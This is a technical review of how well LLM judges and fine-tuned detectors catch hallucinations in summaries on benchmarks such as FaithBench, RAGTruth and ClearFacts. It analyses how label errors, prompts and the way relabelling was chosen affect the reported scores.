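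The filtering also favored items on which human annotators disagreed. Each MNLI item has labels from five people, and the stronger the filtering model, the less those people agreed on the items that remained. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether these items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabeled. The same doubt applies to FaithBench. If its selection also favored summaries that people dispute, detectors of every kind would score badly on them, and some of the detectors' "errors" would be reasonable answers to unclear questions.

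### Scoring the same summaries by a different rule

Tamber and colleagues scored detectors on FaithBench again after changing how they used the labels. Instead of the worst label that any annotator chose, they used the worst label that a majority chose, which changed fewer summaries than one might expect:

| Worst label given by | Unwanted | Questionable | Benign | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
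| Any annotator | 424 | 77 | 74 | 175 |
| A majority | 396 | 67 | 84 | 203 |

The larger change was to leave out every summary whose majority label was questionable or benign. That removed 151 summaries, a fifth of the benchmark, and left only clear hallucinations and fully consistent summaries. The share of hallucinated summaries stayed almost the same, which makes the macro-F1 scores in the two papers easier to compare. The table compares the two approaches.

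| | Bao and colleagues | Tamber and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questionable summaries | Count as hallucinated | Left out |
| Benign summaries | Count as faithful | Left out |
| Summaries scored | 750 | 599 |
| Share hallucinated | 67% | 66% |
| GPT-4o with a prompt by Luo and colleagues | 56.2% (simple version) | 62.5% (step-by-step version) |
| GPT-4o with a FACTS prompt | 52.2% (chain-of-thought version) | 65.9% (JSON version) |

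GPT-4o's best score rose by almost ten points, from 56.2% to 65.9%. We can't credit the whole rise to better labels, because the two papers have no GPT-4o prompt in common. Even the prompts from the same source are different versions.

The reconstructed counts limit how much the new labels alone could have raised GPT-4o's score. With the simple prompt, GPT-4o flagged only 80 of the 501 summaries that Bao and colleagues count as hallucinated. Those 501 include every summary that a majority labeled unwanted, because a majority label can't be worse than the worst label given. So if GPT-4o had kept the same verdicts, it would have flagged at most 80 of the 396 unwanted summaries, a sensitivity of 20%. Even if it had also passed every consistent summary, its balanced accuracy would have been only 60.1%.

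New labels alone could therefore have added at most four points to the 56.2%. The scores of 62.5% and 65.9% exceed that limit by about two and six points, so GPT-4o must have given different verdicts. The most likely reason is the different prompts, but the version of GPT-4o may also have changed. Tamber and colleagues also edited the prompts slightly to make the final answers clearer.

The prompt also matters within each paper, where the labels stay the same. Changing it moved GPT-4o's score by four points in the tests by Bao and colleagues and by more than three points in those by Tamber and colleagues. GPT-4o did better with the JSON prompt than with the step-by-step prompt. The same switch raised o3-mini's score by over five points and Llama-3.3-70B's by nearly eight, although neither model had helped to select the passages. So GPT-4o's gain probably didn't arise only because the step-by-step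 prompt had been used in the selection, which could have lowered its score.

These results also count against the suggestion by Bao and colleagues that step-by-step reasoning misleads GPT-4o. In the later tests, GPT-4o scored higher with step-by-step reasoning than new labels could explain. Luo and colleagues tested an earlier ChatGPT model with and without step-by-step reasoning in the prompt. The step-by-step version raised balanced accuracy by 1.7 to 11 points on five of six datasets and lowered it by 1.6 points on the other.

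Fine-tuned detectors take no prompt of this kind, so they offer a cleaner view of what the labels did. Six of them appear in both papers, judging whole summaries:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, original labels | Balanced accuracy, majority labels without unclear cases |
|---|---|---|
| HHEM-1 | 48.7% | 50.5% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 52.0% | 52.6% |
| AlignScore-base | 51.3% | 51.3% |
| AlignScore-large | 52.0% | 50.3% |
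| MiniCheck-RoBERTa | 52.0% | 55.0% |
| TrueTeacher | 52.9% | 53.3% |

The six detectors gained less than one point on average, so the table shows that disputed labels were not what kept them near 50%. The labels could still have mattered more for GPT-4o. A judge that can tell hallucinated summaries from faithful ones gains whenever a label that wrongly counted against it is removed, but a detector that can hardly tell them apart has little to gain from better labels.

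A result for o3-mini, a better judge, suggests a somewhat larger effect. With the JSON prompt, it scored 68.8% when Tamber and colleagues left out the questionable and benign summaries, and 65.2% when they kept them in. Part of this 3.6-point gap arises because they counted the benign summaries they kept as hallucinated. A judge that accepted a summary that called *Finding Dory* a film would lose credit under this rule, but not under Bao and colleagues' rule. The comparison also covers 72 passages instead of 75.

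With the unclear cases removed, GPT-4o still missed more than 60% of the hallucinations that a majority of annotators considered clear and unwelcome, and rarely flagged summaries without hallucinations. Solving the same equations for the new scores gives a sensitivity of about 29% with the step-by-step prompt and 37% with the JSON prompt, and a specificity of at least 95% with both. These estimates are rougher because Tamber and colleagues give their scores to only one decimal place.

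### New labels for the same passages

Tamber and colleagues kept the annotators' original judgments and only combined them differently. For VeriGray, a benchmark built from many of the same passages, Ding and colleagues discarded the old labels, added summaries by newer models such as GPT-5, and had two annotators label all 2,044 sentences under stricter definitions. Sentences that are true but need outside knowledge to confirm, and sentences that are faithful on one reading and unfaithful on another, each have their own category.

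For their main test, they set these unclear sentences aside and put their definitions in each model judge's prompt. They did not report a score for GPT-4o, but DeepSeek-V3, which also answers without a long reasoning stage, behaved much as GPT-4o had on FaithBench. Even with stricter labels and the unclear cases removed, it flagged only 21% of the unfaithful sentences, though 90% of its flags were correct. Its balanced accuracy was 60.4%, which implies that it passed more than 99% of the faithful sentences.

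Other models did far better with the same prompt and labels. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 79.3%, and GPT-5 scored 82.5%. GPT-5 flagged 71% of the unfaithful sentences, more than three times the share that DeepSeek-V3 caught, and still passed about 94% of the faithful ones. A better judge can therefore catch many of the unfaithful sentences that DeepSeek-V3 missed.

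GPT-5's result can't be read directly as a FaithBench score. VeriGray tests single sentences, and Ding and colleagues dropped passages that contradicted themselves or were less than twice as long as their summaries. GPT-5 also had a small part in the labeling. The annotators rechecked a clear label whenever any of five models, including GPT-5 and GPT-4o, disagreed with it. Rechecking can correct real mistakes, but it gave GPT-5 a chance to have labels changed in its favor, which the DeepSeek models did not have.

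## How accurate are GPT-4o and its successors on ordinary summaries?

On summaries that researchers had not chosen for their difficulty, GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy of 75% to 85%, depending on the collection and the prompt. Some of its successors did clearly better in one comparison, but GPT-6 Sol, tested in October 2026, scored about the same as GPT-4o. GPT-4o had particular trouble with additions that are true but missing from the source.

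### Three collections of summaries

Researchers often test detectors on AggreFact, RAGTruth and TofuEval. AggreFact combines news summaries that several earlier teams had checked by hand. Its most recent part contains summaries by fine-tuned versions of T5, BART and PEGASUS, three models older than ChatGPT. RAGTruth covers three tasks, including summarizing, with responses by GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral-7B and three Llama-2 models. Human annotators marked the words in each response that the source did not support. TofuEval has topic-focused summaries of interviews and meetings. Six language models wrote them, and linguists labeled every sentence.

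All of these summaries come from models that are several years old. Tamber and colleagues warn that results on AggreFact in particular may not apply well to newer models, whose hallucinations can be subtler and harder to find.

### GPT-4o, o3-mini and a small detector

Tamber and colleagues ran the same judges on all three collections, using only the summaries from RAGTruth and only the meetings from TofuEval. The table gives balanced accuracy for some of these judges. "Step-by-step" is the prompt by Luo and colleagues, and "JSON" is the one from Google's FACTS Grounding. Bespoke-MiniCheck is a version of MiniCheck with 7 billion parameters.

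| Detector | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, step-by-step | 80.4% | 85.1% | 81.6% |
| GPT-4o, JSON | 81.6% | 82.6% | 76.3% |
| o3-mini, step-by-step | 82.6% | 83.2% | 75.6% |
| o3-mini, JSON | 82.1% | 79.8% | 69.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B, step-by-step | 78.4% | 81.3% | 83.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B, JSON | 71.6% | 74.0% | 68.8% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck | 79.9% | 79.4% | 78.8% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 76.6% | 64.4% | 69.4% |

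These scores are far above GPT-4o's 56% on FaithBench, but a judge with a balanced accuracy of 82% still makes many errors. Its error rates on summaries with hallucinations and summaries without them average 18%.

Bespoke-MiniCheck came close to GPT-4o, averaging 79.4% over the three collections, compared with 82.4% for GPT-4o with the step-by-step prompt and 80.2% with the JSON prompt. On TofuEval it beat o3-mini with either prompt. Anyone with a suitable graphics card can run a model of this size, so a company with millions of summaries to check might accept the small loss in accuracy. Other fine-tuned detectors did much worse. HHEM-2.1-Open reached only 64.4% on RAGTruth, although Vectara had trained it partly on RAGTruth's training examples.

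More reasoning did not reliably help. Even when Tamber and colleagues set o3-mini to its highest level of reasoning, it beat GPT-4o only on AggreFact, and by two points at most.

The choice of prompt often mattered more than the choice of model. On TofuEval, switching from the step-by-step prompt to the JSON prompt lowered GPT-4o's score by about five points and Qwen-2.5-72B's by almost 15. Qwen was the better judge with the step-by-step prompt but scored more than seven points below GPT-4o with the JSON prompt, so a test using only one prompt could have favored either model.

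The best prompt also varied between collections of summaries, so a prompt that works well on one needs testing again on the next. The JSON prompt was better for GPT-4o on FaithBench and slightly better on AggreFact, but worse on RAGTruth and TofuEval. With the RAGAS prompt, which checks a summary claim by claim, GPT-4o's score fell to between 75% and 76% on AggreFact, RAGTruth and TofuEval, although RAGAS had the best score in the original FaithBench tests.

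### Newer models on the same claims

*FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with several later models on 12 datasets, including claims from all three collections. Its scores are macro-F1 for single claims, so they can't be compared with the balanced accuracies for whole summaries above. It also used a version of the data from which other researchers had removed doubtful labels. The models' scores in the table can still be compared directly with each other.

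| Detector | AggreFact (CNN) | AggreFact (XSum) | RAGTruth | TofuEval (interviews) | TofuEval (meetings) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.3 | 74.9 | 81.8 | 71.5 | 76.9 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 74.1 | 73.6 | 89.1 | 75.9 | 86.3 | 79.8 |
| o3 | 67.8 | 77.2 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 83.8 | 78.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.9 | 72.7 | 89.2 | 85.4 | 79.8 | 83.0 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck | 70.0 | 72.7 | 86.9 | 74.3 | 77.8 | 76.3 |
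| FaithLens | 84.9 | 79.0 | 86.8 | 85.1 | 87.2 | 84.6 |

GPT-5.2 averaged nearly ten points more than GPT-4o. Each column is based on only about 100 claims, so a difference of a few points in a single column means little. That includes GPT-5.2's slightly lower score on XSum, a set of one-sentence news summaries. The gap in the averages is less likely to be due to chance.

FaithLens is a detector with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned by Si and colleagues. It averaged 86.4 over all 12 datasets, almost the same as GPT-5.2 at 86.1. Checking about 1,200 claims cost roughly 10 cents with FaithLens, $7.30 with GPT-4o and $15.30 with GPT-5.2. Si and colleagues have an interest in this result, but it is consistent with Bespoke-MiniCheck's strong performance in the tests by Tamber and colleagues.

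In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) tested two cheaper models, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on whole summaries of news articles. They turned the models' reasoning off or down to its minimum, and asked for a short reason for each verdict and the first hallucinated words, if any. GPT-5 Mini judged 88.7% of the 1,600 summaries in the SummEval dataset correctly, and Gemini 86.9%. A judge that passed every summary would have scored 81.6%, because only 18.4% of them count as hallucinated.

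Atasoy and colleagues list every case in which a model disagreed with the original label on a smaller dataset, QAGS-C. Of the 122 hallucinated summaries, GPT-5 Mini missed 22 and Gemini missed 13. Of the 113 faithful ones, GPT-5 Mini wrongly flagged 11 and Gemini 16. These counts work out to a balanced accuracy of 86.1% for GPT-5 Mini and 87.6% for Gemini.

The breakdown for SummEval covers only the first 100 of more than 240 disagreements. If those are typical, GPT-5 Mini's balanced accuracy was roughly 81% and Gemini's roughly 82%, and GPT-5 Mini missed almost a third of the hallucinated summaries. Some of these misses may be labeling errors. The labels are also strict, since a summary counts as hallucinated if any of three experts gave it less than full marks for consistency.

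### GPT-6 Sol and the decision models on RAGTruth

The comparison by Liu and colleagues, in which GPT-6 Sol and the much cheaper Perplexity Decider had almost identical scores of about 82.7% with opposite kinds of errors, used all three of RAGTruth's tasks. Besides summaries, RAGTruth contains answers to questions and short descriptions of businesses written from structured data. The results for each task look quite different:

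| Judge | All tasks | Answers | Summaries | Business descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 82.7% | 81% | 82% | 79% |
| Perplexity Decider | 82.7% | 81% | 72% | 86% |
| Jev | 82.5% | 82% | 74% | 82% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 64.0% | 65% | 66% | 51% |

GPT-6 Sol beat Perplexity Decider by ten points on summaries. The two tied overall because Perplexity Decider did better on business descriptions.

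GPT-6 Sol's overall score is also higher than its score on any of the three tasks. This can happen when hallucinations are more common in one task and the judge flags more responses there. Suppose that 20 of 100 summaries and 60 of 100 business descriptions contain hallucinations, and that a judge passes every summary and flags every description. Its balanced accuracy is 50% on each task but 71% on the two combined, because it catches 60 of the 80 hallucinations and passes 80 of the 120 faithful responses.

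Business descriptions seem to contain more hallucinations than summaries do. When Tamber and colleagues gave RAGTruth's tasks to newer models, their automatic judge flagged hallucinations in 77 of 150 descriptions by Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 19 of 150 summaries. The balanced accuracies they report for GPT-4o on RAGTruth cover only summaries, so the fair comparison is with GPT-6 Sol's 82% on summaries, not its 82.7% overall.

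GPT-4o scored 82.6% or 85.1%, depending on the prompt, when it judged each of RAGTruth's summaries as a whole. GPT-6 Sol therefore did no better than a model more than two years older, which shows that a newer model is not automatically a better judge. The result may be partly due to how Liu and colleagues used GPT-6 Sol. They tried only one prompt, which asked for a verdict with probabilities and no explanation, whereas GPT-4o's higher score came with a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning. Changing only the prompt shifted some judges' scores by ten points or more in the earlier tests, so GPT-6 Sol might well do better with a different prompt.

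GPT-6 Luna's results are more worrying, because OpenAI recommends it to developers as the replacement for GPT-4o. Liu and colleagues ran it through an OpenAI interface that returns only one of a fixed set of answers. It missed 2% of the hallucinated responses but wrongly flagged 70% of the others. It might do better if allowed to write out its reasoning, but anyone moving a checking system from GPT-4o to GPT-6 Luna should first test it on their own labeled summaries.

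### Which errors the cheap judges miss

The difference between GPT-6 Sol and Perplexity Decider was largest when a response contained few hallucinations or only subtle ones. When annotators had marked three or more hallucinations in a response, Perplexity Decider caught 96% of such responses and GPT-6 Sol caught 99%. When they had marked only one, Perplexity Decider caught 57% and GPT-6 Sol 91%. When they considered every hallucination in a response subtle, Perplexity Decider caught 42% and GPT-6 Sol 78%, though there were only 77 such responses.

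Accuracy also depended on which model wrote the response. Perplexity Decider had a balanced accuracy of 85% on responses by Llama-2 and Mistral-7B but only 54% on those by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-6 Sol stayed between 78% and 81%. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are old now, but they were the strongest models in RAGTruth. If current models also make fewer and subtler errors, cheap judges will probably be less accurate on their summaries than RAGTruth's overall scores suggest.

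Liu and colleagues also combined the cheap judges in what they call a confidence cascade. Perplexity Decider judges every response, and the 20% with the least confident verdicts go to Jev, a decision model from the company TypeSafe AI. This raised balanced accuracy over RAGTruth's three tasks to 84.6%, about two points above GPT-6 Sol. Checking 1,000 responses cost about 5 cents, compared with about $4.10 for GPT-6 Sol.

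The researchers tried several figures on the same responses, and 20% did best. When they chose the figure on one part of the data and tested it on another, the lead shrank to 1.6 points, which could be due to chance. The cost saving is still large. But on summaries alone, the two members of the cascade score only 72% and 74%, so together they would probably fall short of GPT-6 Sol.

GPT-6 Sol would be a poor first judge in a cascade, which depends on the judge being less confident when it is wrong. Averaged over the study's five kinds of error, 88% of its verdicts and 69% of its mistakes came with at least 90% confidence. Sending a person only the verdicts below that level would leave most of its mistakes uncorrected.

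### Additions that are true but not in the source

A language model judging a summary can draw on its general knowledge as well as the source. When a summary adds something the source doesn't support, that knowledge can help the model catch the addition if it is false, but can get in the way if it is true, because the model then has to reject a statement that agrees with what it has learned.

*Evaluating LLMs’ Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization* (Qi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduced FHSumBench, a benchmark that tests how LLMs judge summaries containing added information, true or false. The researchers built it from news summaries that people had already checked. Software found a name in each summary and added a short description from Wikidata, a public database of facts. True additions used the correct description, and false ones used a random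 description of something else. In one example, a summary mentions a hospital in Belfast. The true version adds that Belfast is "a city of the United Kingdom" and the false version that it is "a city in America."

The benchmark has 501 summaries with a true addition, 410 with a false one and 425 with none. GPT-4o had to say whether each summary was faithful to the article and whether it was factually correct. Its answer counted as right only if both parts were right. The table gives the percentage it got right with each of three versions of the prompt.

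| Prompt | True addition | False addition | No addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 40.5% | 94.9% | 50.6% |
| Verdict only, with three examples | 47.1% | 88.5% | 47.8% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 21.8% | 94.4% | 73.4% |

GPT-4o recognized almost all of the false additions but fewer than half of the true ones. Step-by-step reasoning made it more likely to accept a summary as clean, which raised its accuracy on summaries with no addition but lowered it on those with a true one.

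GPT-4o can detect a hallucination and still give a wrong answer here. One summary described Scotland as a "home nation of the United Kingdom," which the article did not say. With the verdict-only prompt, GPT-4o correctly called the summary unfaithful but incorrectly called it factually wrong. With step-by-step reasoning, it noted that the phrase was true but irrelevant, then concluded that the summary was faithful, which would let the hallucination through.

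Qi and colleagues read 30 errors that GPT-4o made with the step-by-step prompt. In 19 of them, it passed the summary as free of hallucinations because it either relied on its own knowledge or assumed that the article contained the added fact. If the 30 are typical of its errors on summaries that added a true fact missing from the article, GPT-4o passed about half of all such summaries. It passed at most 6% of the summaries that added a false fact.

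The artificial design probably exaggerates the contrast. Random descriptions are often absurd, which makes the false additions easy to spot, and real summaries rarely add facts so uniformly. But GPT-4o showed a similar pattern on M-XSum, an older set of model-written summaries that contain the models' own hallucinations. With the verdict-only prompt, it classified 50% of the true additions and 84% of the false ones correctly. With step-by-step reasoning, those figures were 26% and 87%. True additions make up only 8% of that set, so the figures for them are rough.

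With two of the prompts, GPT-4o got only about half of the untouched summaries right. This is puzzling, because on FaithBench it had hardly ever flagged a faithful summary. Some of the "clean" summaries may still have contained additions, because Qi and colleagues made part of the benchmark by deleting false additions from existing summaries, which could have left true ones behind. The second question, about factual correctness, gave GPT-4o another way to be wrong.

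Qi and colleagues tested seven sizes of Qwen2.5 with the verdict-only prompt, and larger models did not solve the problem. The 14-billion-parameter version got 41% of the true additions right, but the 72-billion-parameter version got only 18%. The larger version did better on clean summaries, at 76% compared with 66%, so it seems to have accepted more summaries of both kinds. A larger model usually stores more facts, which may make it even less likely to flag a true addition.

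Making GPT-4o look for evidence helped in some cases. In one method, it checked each claim against passages retrieved from the article, then looked for background knowledge that the article lacked. This corrected its verdicts on 11 of the 19 summaries that it had wrongly passed. But over the whole benchmark, the method got 44% of the true additions right, hardly more than the simplest prompt, and its score on false additions fell to 83%.

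How much these misses matter depends on what the summary is for. Telling a newspaper reader that Belfast is in the United Kingdom does no harm, and FaithBench's annotators would probably have called that addition benign. But a model summarizing a patient's record might fill in the usual dose of a drug, twice a day, when the record doesn't give one. The addition may well be true, and a judge may let it pass because it matches the usual dose. A doctor reading the summary would then mistake the model's guess for something a colleague had recorded.

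## What limits the score that any detector can reach?

The "ceiling" on a detector's score can mean the best result so far, such as the 62% on FaithBench, which a better model or prompt may raise. It can also mean the limit set by mistakes in the human labels, which would lower even a perfect detector's score. Or it can mean a limit in principle, which no detector could pass even with better models and labels. Wrong and disputed labels have lowered the scores of strong models by about ten points on some collections, but they explain little of why GPT-4o scores only 56% on FaithBench. A 2025 proof that detecting hallucinations is usually impossible does not apply to a judge that is given the source.

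### How wrong labels change a score

Suppose a detector gives the correct verdict on a share *a* of summaries, and a share *e* of the human labels are wrong. If the wrong labels fall at random, the detector matches the label in two situations: both are right, or both are wrong. With only two possible verdicts, two wrong answers always match. Therefore:

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

A perfect detector has an *a* of 1, so it scores 1 − e. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a perfect detector scores 90%, a detector that is right 80% of the time scores 74%, and a coin toss still scores 50%. The formula also works for balanced accuracy, provided that the share of wrong labels is the same among summaries labeled faithful as among those labeled hallucinated.

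Another way to write it shows who loses most:

measured accuracy − 50% = (1 − 2e) × (a − 50%)

Random label errors move a detector's score toward 50%, so they lower a good detector's score by many points and a poor one's by very few. GPT-6 Sol's 82% on RAGTruth's summaries would correspond to a true score of about 86% if 5% of the labels in each class were wrong. GPT-4o's 56.2% on FaithBench would correspond to only about 60%, even if 20% were wrong. A perfect detector would score as low as 62% only if 38% of the labels were wrong. FaithBench's annotators disagreed a good deal, but nothing suggests errors on that scale.

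A few wrong labels lower a detector's balanced accuracy more when hallucinations are rare. If 100 of 1,000 summaries are hallucinated and 5% of the labels are flipped at random, 140 summaries are labeled hallucinated, but 45 of those are faithful. A perfect detector flags only 95 of the 140, or 68%, and passes 855 of the 860 labeled faithful. Its balanced accuracy is 84%, even though 95% of the labels are correct.

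Real label errors are seldom random, so a detector trained on labels from the same annotators may learn their mistakes and score higher than 1 − e. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) seems to describe such a case. The researchers took 160 items from each of four datasets, which cover news summaries, dialogue, fact-checking and paraphrases. A group of four language models relabeled them, and two of the researchers rechecked every label that the group disputed. They found that 6% to 21% of the labels in each dataset were wrong, and 13% overall, so a perfect detector would have scored about 87% on the original labels.

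GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 74% on the original labels to 83% on the corrected ones. This fits the formula well, since a detector that is right 83% of the time should score 74% when 13% of the labels are wrong. The formula fails for a small detector that the team had fine-tuned on other items from the same datasets. That detector scored 87% on both sets of labels, so it matched the original label on about half of the items whose labels changed. Another fine-tuned detector fell from 76% to 73%. A company that used the original labels to choose between these detectors and GPT-4o would have underrated GPT-4o.

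### ClearFacts and GrayFacts

*Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) rechecked items from 14 public benchmarks, including AggreFact, RAGTruth and TofuEval. Each item is a document and a statement, labeled by whether the document supports the statement. The team first had a language model remove statements that can't be checked on their own, such as "This is not considered overpopulation," where it is unclear what "this" refers to. That filter removed about 42% of the items, and another removed statements copied almost word for word from the document. The team then kept 1,749 items, about half of them labeled as supported.

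GPT-4o, o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B each judged every item and gave reasons. At least one model's verdict differed from the existing label on about 40% of the items. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, then checked whether the dissenting model's reasons covered the whole statement, led to its verdict and were sound at each step. The reasons passed all three checks for 344 items. Two of the researchers read each of these, which took about four minutes per item, and decided whether the model's reasoning was correct and whether anything in it was debatable.

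| Finding | Items | Share of the 1,749 |
|---|---|---|
| The label was wrong | 117 | 6.7% |
| The item was ambiguous | 159 | 9.1% |
| The label was right and the model wrong | 68 | 3.9% |

Telling these apart was hard. The two readers of each item agreed only 52% of the time at first, and the team went over many of the disagreements again. In one ambiguous item, a model treated "Red Devils" and "United" as the same football club. A reader who knows that Manchester United is nicknamed the Red Devils would accept the statement, but another might not. More often, items were ambiguous because the document left something out or only hinted at it (38% of ambiguous items), or because the wording had several meanings (30%).

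Seo and colleagues corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous items to make ClearFacts, a benchmark of 1,590 items. The 159 ambiguous items, with their original labels, became GrayFacts. The table gives macro-F1 for four of the nine models they ranked.

| Model | Before cleaning | ClearFacts | GrayFacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 86.0 | 26.7 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 85.4 | 9.4 |
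| MiniCheck (7B) | 73.4 | 81.2 | 30.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 | 67.2 | 13.5 |

Every model's score rose, but some rose more than others, and MiniCheck, the only fine-tuned detector in the ranking, fell from second place to fifth. Seo and colleagues left GPT-4o out of the ranking because it had helped choose which labels to recheck, but it scored 83.3 on ClearFacts with the same prompt.

Before the cleaning, a perfect detector would have scored an estimated 89%. It would have matched the 1,473 labels that were neither wrong nor ambiguous and none of the 117 wrong ones. If the 159 ambiguous labels were coin tosses, it would have matched about half of them, for a total of 1,552.5 out of 1,749. (This is plain accuracy, but macro-F1 is almost the same when the classes are about equal in size.) Claude's 76.0 was therefore about 13 points below the score of a perfect detector, although it was 24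 points below 100.

The coin-toss assumption is generous, because o1 scored 9.4 on GrayFacts, which means it disagreed with roughly nine in ten of the labels there. A perfect detector that labeled ambiguous items as o1 does would have scored about 85% before the cleaning.

The way the team collected the GrayFacts items made the low scores likely. An item could enter GrayFacts only if a strong model's verdict had contradicted its label, and strong models tend to contradict the same labels. Comparing the models with each other is more informative. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1 gave the same verdict on 85% of the ClearFacts items but on only 69% of the GrayFacts items, so the ambiguous items were less clear-cut for the models too.

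The models still made mistakes after the labels were cleaned. Claude was 14 points short of a perfect score on ClearFacts. The researchers sided with the label over a model on 68 items. In almost half of these, the model had overlooked a small detail of the statement, and in most of the others it had misread the evidence.

### Did the models choose corrections in their own favor?

Nahum and colleagues and Seo and colleagues rechecked only labels that models disputed, as was done for VeriGray. Nobody rechecked the labels that the models accepted, so the corrections could reduce the number of errors counted against those models but never increase it.

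Medical researchers call this discrepant resolution. A laboratory compares a new test with an established one, retests only the samples on which the two disagree, and counts the new test as correct whenever the retest agrees with it. The US Food and Drug Administration discusses the problems with this practice in an appendix to its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests*.

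The size of the bias depends on whether the judge and the annotators make the same mistakes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 labels are wrong and a judge is right on 800 items. Researchers then recheck every label that differs from the judge's answer and correct the wrong ones.

| | Score on original labels | Score after rechecking | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge's mistakes are independent of the annotators' | 74% | 82% | 80% |
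| The judge agrees with half of the wrong labels | 80% | 85% | 80% |

If the judge's mistakes are independent of the annotators', the score after rechecking is two points too high, but it is still more accurate than the original score, which was off by six. If the judge shares many of the annotators' mistakes, the original score was already correct and the rechecked score is five points too high.

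Some evidence suggests that the gains are mostly real. Seo and colleagues did not use Claude 3.7 Sonnet or o1 to choose which labels to recheck, yet those models' scores rose by 10.0 and 12.7 points. Nahum and colleagues did not use GPT-4o to choose theirs, and its score rose by nine points. This only partly rules out bias from the selection, because Seo and colleagues did use o3-mini and Nahum and colleagues used GPT-4, and models from one company probably share many mistakes.

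How the researchers rechecked the labels also matters. Seo and colleagues read a model's reasoning before deciding whether the model was right, and a fluent argument might have swayed them. The experts in Nahum and colleagues' study saw neither the original label nor the models' verdict. They upheld the original label in about half of the disputes, so they did not simply side with the models.

The direction of the corrections in ClearFacts is a reason for some doubt. The number of items labeled unsupported fell from about 870 to 693, while the number labeled supported rose slightly, to 897, even though the team had removed the ambiguous items. Most of the corrections must therefore have changed "unsupported" to "supported." GPT-4o was one of the models that picked labels for rechecking, and its usual mistake on FaithBench was to miss hallucinations.

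Rechecking a random sample of the labels that no model disputed would resolve much of this uncertainty. Seo and colleagues say they skipped these labels because preliminary tests had found few problems among them, but they give no figures. Until someone checks such a sample, the ten-point gains are best read as somewhat too large.

### Do annotators forgive a single error?

Annotators also pass summaries they should reject. Laban, Kryściński and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs as Factual Reasoners*, examined 101 AggreFact summaries that people had labeled consistent but GPT-4 had flagged. In 80 of them, GPT-4's explanation identified at least one real error, so at least 6% of the labels the team tested were wrong.

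*Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) offers an explanation. Most benchmarks define a summary as faithful only if every sentence in it is faithful, but an annotator who gives a single verdict on the whole summary may judge by general impression and pass it if most of it is right.

The benchmarks did not label individual sentences, so to test this, the researchers had five open models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, label each sentence as faithful (1) or unfaithful (0). They combined the sentence labels in two ways. The strict rule takes the lowest value, so a three-sentence summary with one unfaithful sentence scores 0. The averaging rule takes the mean, so the same summary scores 0.67. If annotators follow the strict rule and the models make few enough mistakes, the strict score should correlate better with the benchmark's labels than the average does. The table shows the correlations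 for the largest model, Qwen3-32B, and the number of models, out of five, for which the average correlated better.

| Benchmark | Texts | Strict rule | Average | Models favoring the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 1,017 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 |
| AggreFact-Other | 644 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 5 of 5 |
| DiverSumm | 563 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 |
| HaluEval | 20,000 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 5 of 5 |

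The result is clearest on HaluEval, but nobody annotated its summaries, so it provides no evidence about annotators. The dataset consists of 10,000 published summaries, which were assumed to be faithful, and a hallucinated version of each written by ChatGPT. AggreFact-Other is also weak evidence. It consists mostly of answers to questions, and more than half of the "sentences" in a sample the team checked were fragments or otherwise impossible to judge. For two of the five models, the best match on AggreFact-Other came from a rule that passes a text if any one of its sentences is faithful, which no annotator would plausibly follow. The results on AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm are mixed.

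Mistakes by the models could also produce the pattern. Under the strict rule, one false alarm is enough to fail a whole summary, so an unreliable model makes the rule match the labels poorly even if the annotators followed it. Zhang and colleagues calculated that a model would have to mislabel 17.5% of sentences on AggreFact-CNN, and 32.2% on AggreFact-Other, to produce the pattern. On the other two benchmarks, no error rate below 50% would be enough.

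One of the researchers then labeled the sentences of 25 texts from each benchmark by hand. The models' estimated error rates were all below the limits, at 12% to 16% on AggreFact-CNN and 14% to 29% on AggreFact-Other. The paper states that the 95% confidence intervals are below the limits too, but in its own results the upper ends of the intervals on AggreFact-CNN are 22% to 26%, above the limit of 17.5%.

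The manual audit is stronger evidence that the labels contain errors. The team looked for texts labeled faithful in which all five models had flagged at least one sentence. These made up 2% of the texts labeled faithful in AggreFact-CNN, 7% in DiverSumm and 40% in AggreFact-Other. An annotator reviewed a sample of 51 flagged sentences from these three benchmarks and judged 37 of them unfaithful. One of the 37 says that the football team Leicester City beat Arsenal and West Brom back to back, but the article supports only the win over West Brom. The annotator knew that the models had flagged all 51 sentences, which may have encouraged agreement.

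Zhang and colleagues repeated the test inside single sentences, on two datasets with human labels for each sentence. They split the sentences into about five claims each and had the same models check every claim. The average beat the strict rule for all five models on both datasets. But when the team reviewed 20 sentences in which all five models had rejected a claim, it confirmed only 9 of the errors. Some of those were tiny, such as "Resolution 20-0386" where the source has "21-0386". The team did not measure the models' error rate on claims, so false alarms may explain much of the average's advantage.

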